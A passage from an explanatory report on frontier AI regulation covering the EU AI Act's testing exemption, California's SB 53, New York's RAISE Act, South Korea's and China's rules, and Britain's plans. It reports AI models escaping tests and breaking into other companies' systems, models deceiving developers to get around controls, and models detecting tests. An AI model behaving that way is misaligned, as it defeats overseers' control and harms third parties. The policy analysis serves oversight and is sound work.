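Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can investigate these incidents, because they happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before release, and that Article 2(8) puts work of this kind outside the Act's scope.

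Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat a model's escape from a test as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

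The Commission also argued more broadly to Tech Policy Press that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Act's wording gives this some support. Providers must assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release or use, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The AI Office may also ask a provider about its internal testing before requesting access to the model.

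These provisions help the Commission most when the model involved is already on the market or later reaches it. They help less in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. Such a model does not easily fit the plain wording of the definition. The official's test, whether the model affected the market, also differs from the Act's, which is whether a company placed the model on the market.

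The Commission might avoid the problem by looking at the company's released models. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Bastians and Herbosch likewise argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but future incidents may not be.

If Scannell is right, Europe's binding law misses some of the most dangerous work, while the voluntary Paris Declaration covers that work but cannot be enforced.

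### California and New York make developers follow their own policies

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

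A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests models against them, decides on releases, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. The law does not specify the thresholds, the tests or a minimum level of security. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

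Requiring a company to follow its own framework makes its promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to be cautious about what it promises. Suppose one developer's framework says that two people must approve every copy of its model weights, and another's says that it uses "appropriate" controls. Both frameworks may be lawful. If an engineer at each company then copies the weights without approval, the first company has plainly broken its framework, while the second can argue that its controls were appropriate. Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

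SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which could matter a great deal because outsiders seldom learn of a problem unless an insider tells them.

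The definition of a reportable incident is narrower. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model escaped a test and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the incident might therefore not count, even though it is the kind of event regulators would most like to learn from.

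The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought it much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee large developers.

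Fines under the state laws are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum of $1 million for one violation is 0.005% of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. A violation in California could still cost a company more than the fine through bad publicity, lost contracts or private lawsuits.

Some states are considering or adopting different designs. According to Huxiu, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act lists development itself as a trigger for regulation. The commentary also describes annual third-party audits as one way state laws indirectly reach the training process.

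The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. A budget bill included a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so developers still have to comply with SB 53 for now.

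### South Korea's act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It legally requires developers of very large models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to set up a system for managing safety incidents. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is less than a large developer would spend on a single serious test. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

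### China sets quotas and pass rates

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include most public chatbots, must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, describes what the assessment should contain. The standard is formally only recommended, but companies need to satisfy the regulator to complete the filing. The standard's main numbers come from a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024.

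| Check | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| People review a random sample of the training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The service answers questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| The service faces questions it should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| The service faces questions it should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

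These numbers give a developer a clear target and let a regulator compare two services. They also set the minimum amount of testing, which Canada's code leaves to each signatory. The last two checks work well together because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the first of them but fail the second.

The pass rates are imprecise because they are measured on samples. A service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89%, just below the 90% standard, would still have about a 17% chance of getting at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000. If the developer could draw five independent samples and submit the best, that chance would rise to about 60%. A rule that sets a pass rate therefore also has to control who draws the sample and how many attempts count.

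More seriously, a number can measure the wrong thing. A reviewer who sampled 4,000 items from the largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' study would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned document. Even if the reviewer found one, the dataset would still pass, because the standard allows up to 160 unacceptable items in the sample.

China's list of risks mostly covers content, including political content that the government forbids, as well as discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of individual rights. Counting forbidden answers is easier than measuring whether a model could help plan a long cyberattack or would deceive its developer. A service could score 100% without showing whether its model would do either. The Interim Measures also exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so China's rules have a gap similar to the one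 now in dispute in Europe.

### The case for binding duties

A law's most obvious advantage is that it covers companies that would not volunteer, which may be the ones with the weakest safeguards. Even for companies that signed the White House commitments, researchers could find published evidence for only about half of what the companies had agreed to do.

A law also puts competitors on more equal terms by applying the same duty to all of them. This largely removes Anthropic's argument against stopping alone, at least where the law applies. The EU can influence developers outside Europe because they want to sell there, but it lacks that leverage over a developer willing to give up European customers.

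Investigators with legal powers can look for things a company would rather not show. METR saw Anthropic's private records only by invitation. Under the AI Act, the Commission chooses what to ask for and can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

In the RubyGems case, the public learned of the incident from independent researchers even though a legal reporting duty existed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, wrote that information requests "are not enough to enforce the AI Act". Companies will take the duty more seriously if the Commission shows that it will penalise a failure to report.

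### The case against

Opponents argue that the tests are too immature to put into law, given the problems with elicitation, the small size of uplift studies and the chance that models detect they are being tested. A legislature that fixed a method today could force developers to spend money on bad measurements for years. The EU avoided this by referring to the state of the art instead of a fixed method, but a developer may not know whether its tests were good enough until the Commission objects.

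Legal duties can also encourage box-ticking. If a company can be fined for a missing document, it has a strong reason to produce one and have lawyers remove anything that might be used against it. Engineers may become less willing to write down doubts. Voluntary frameworks have this problem too, but fear of liability can make it worse.

The burden of compliance is real. EU lawmakers acknowledged in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, that late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight had made it "heavier than expected". They were writing about high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, rather than frontier models. The burden is a weaker objection for frontier developers, because the $500 million revenue threshold in the American laws spares small companies, and any company with the money to train a frontier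 model can also afford to report on it.

Laws are slow to change, as critics say, but they can move faster when there is enough political agreement. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and some of its rules will not apply until August 2027. Its definitions date from before agents could break out of tests, which is partly why lawyers are now arguing about the exemption. But the July 2026 amendments, which included a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, took less than eight months from proposal to adoption.

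These objections are strong against a legal pass mark for dangerous capabilities, because there is no agreed way to measure those capabilities. They are much weaker against requiring a company to report a break-in, keep its test records, answer an investigator truthfully or give a government tester access to the model. These duties do not depend on a mature science of testing, and they are the ones voluntary frameworks have had the most trouble securing.

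### Britain puts international principles first

Britain is seeking international agreement on AI before it legislates. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

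A reasonable argument for this order is that most frontier developers are based abroad and would find a common set of rules harder to avoid than a British one. But the G20 includes the United States and China, whose governments did not sign the Paris Declaration, so the compact may take a long time or end up vague. Meanwhile, Britain could pass a short law, without other governments' agreement, giving UK AISI a right to test models sold in the country.
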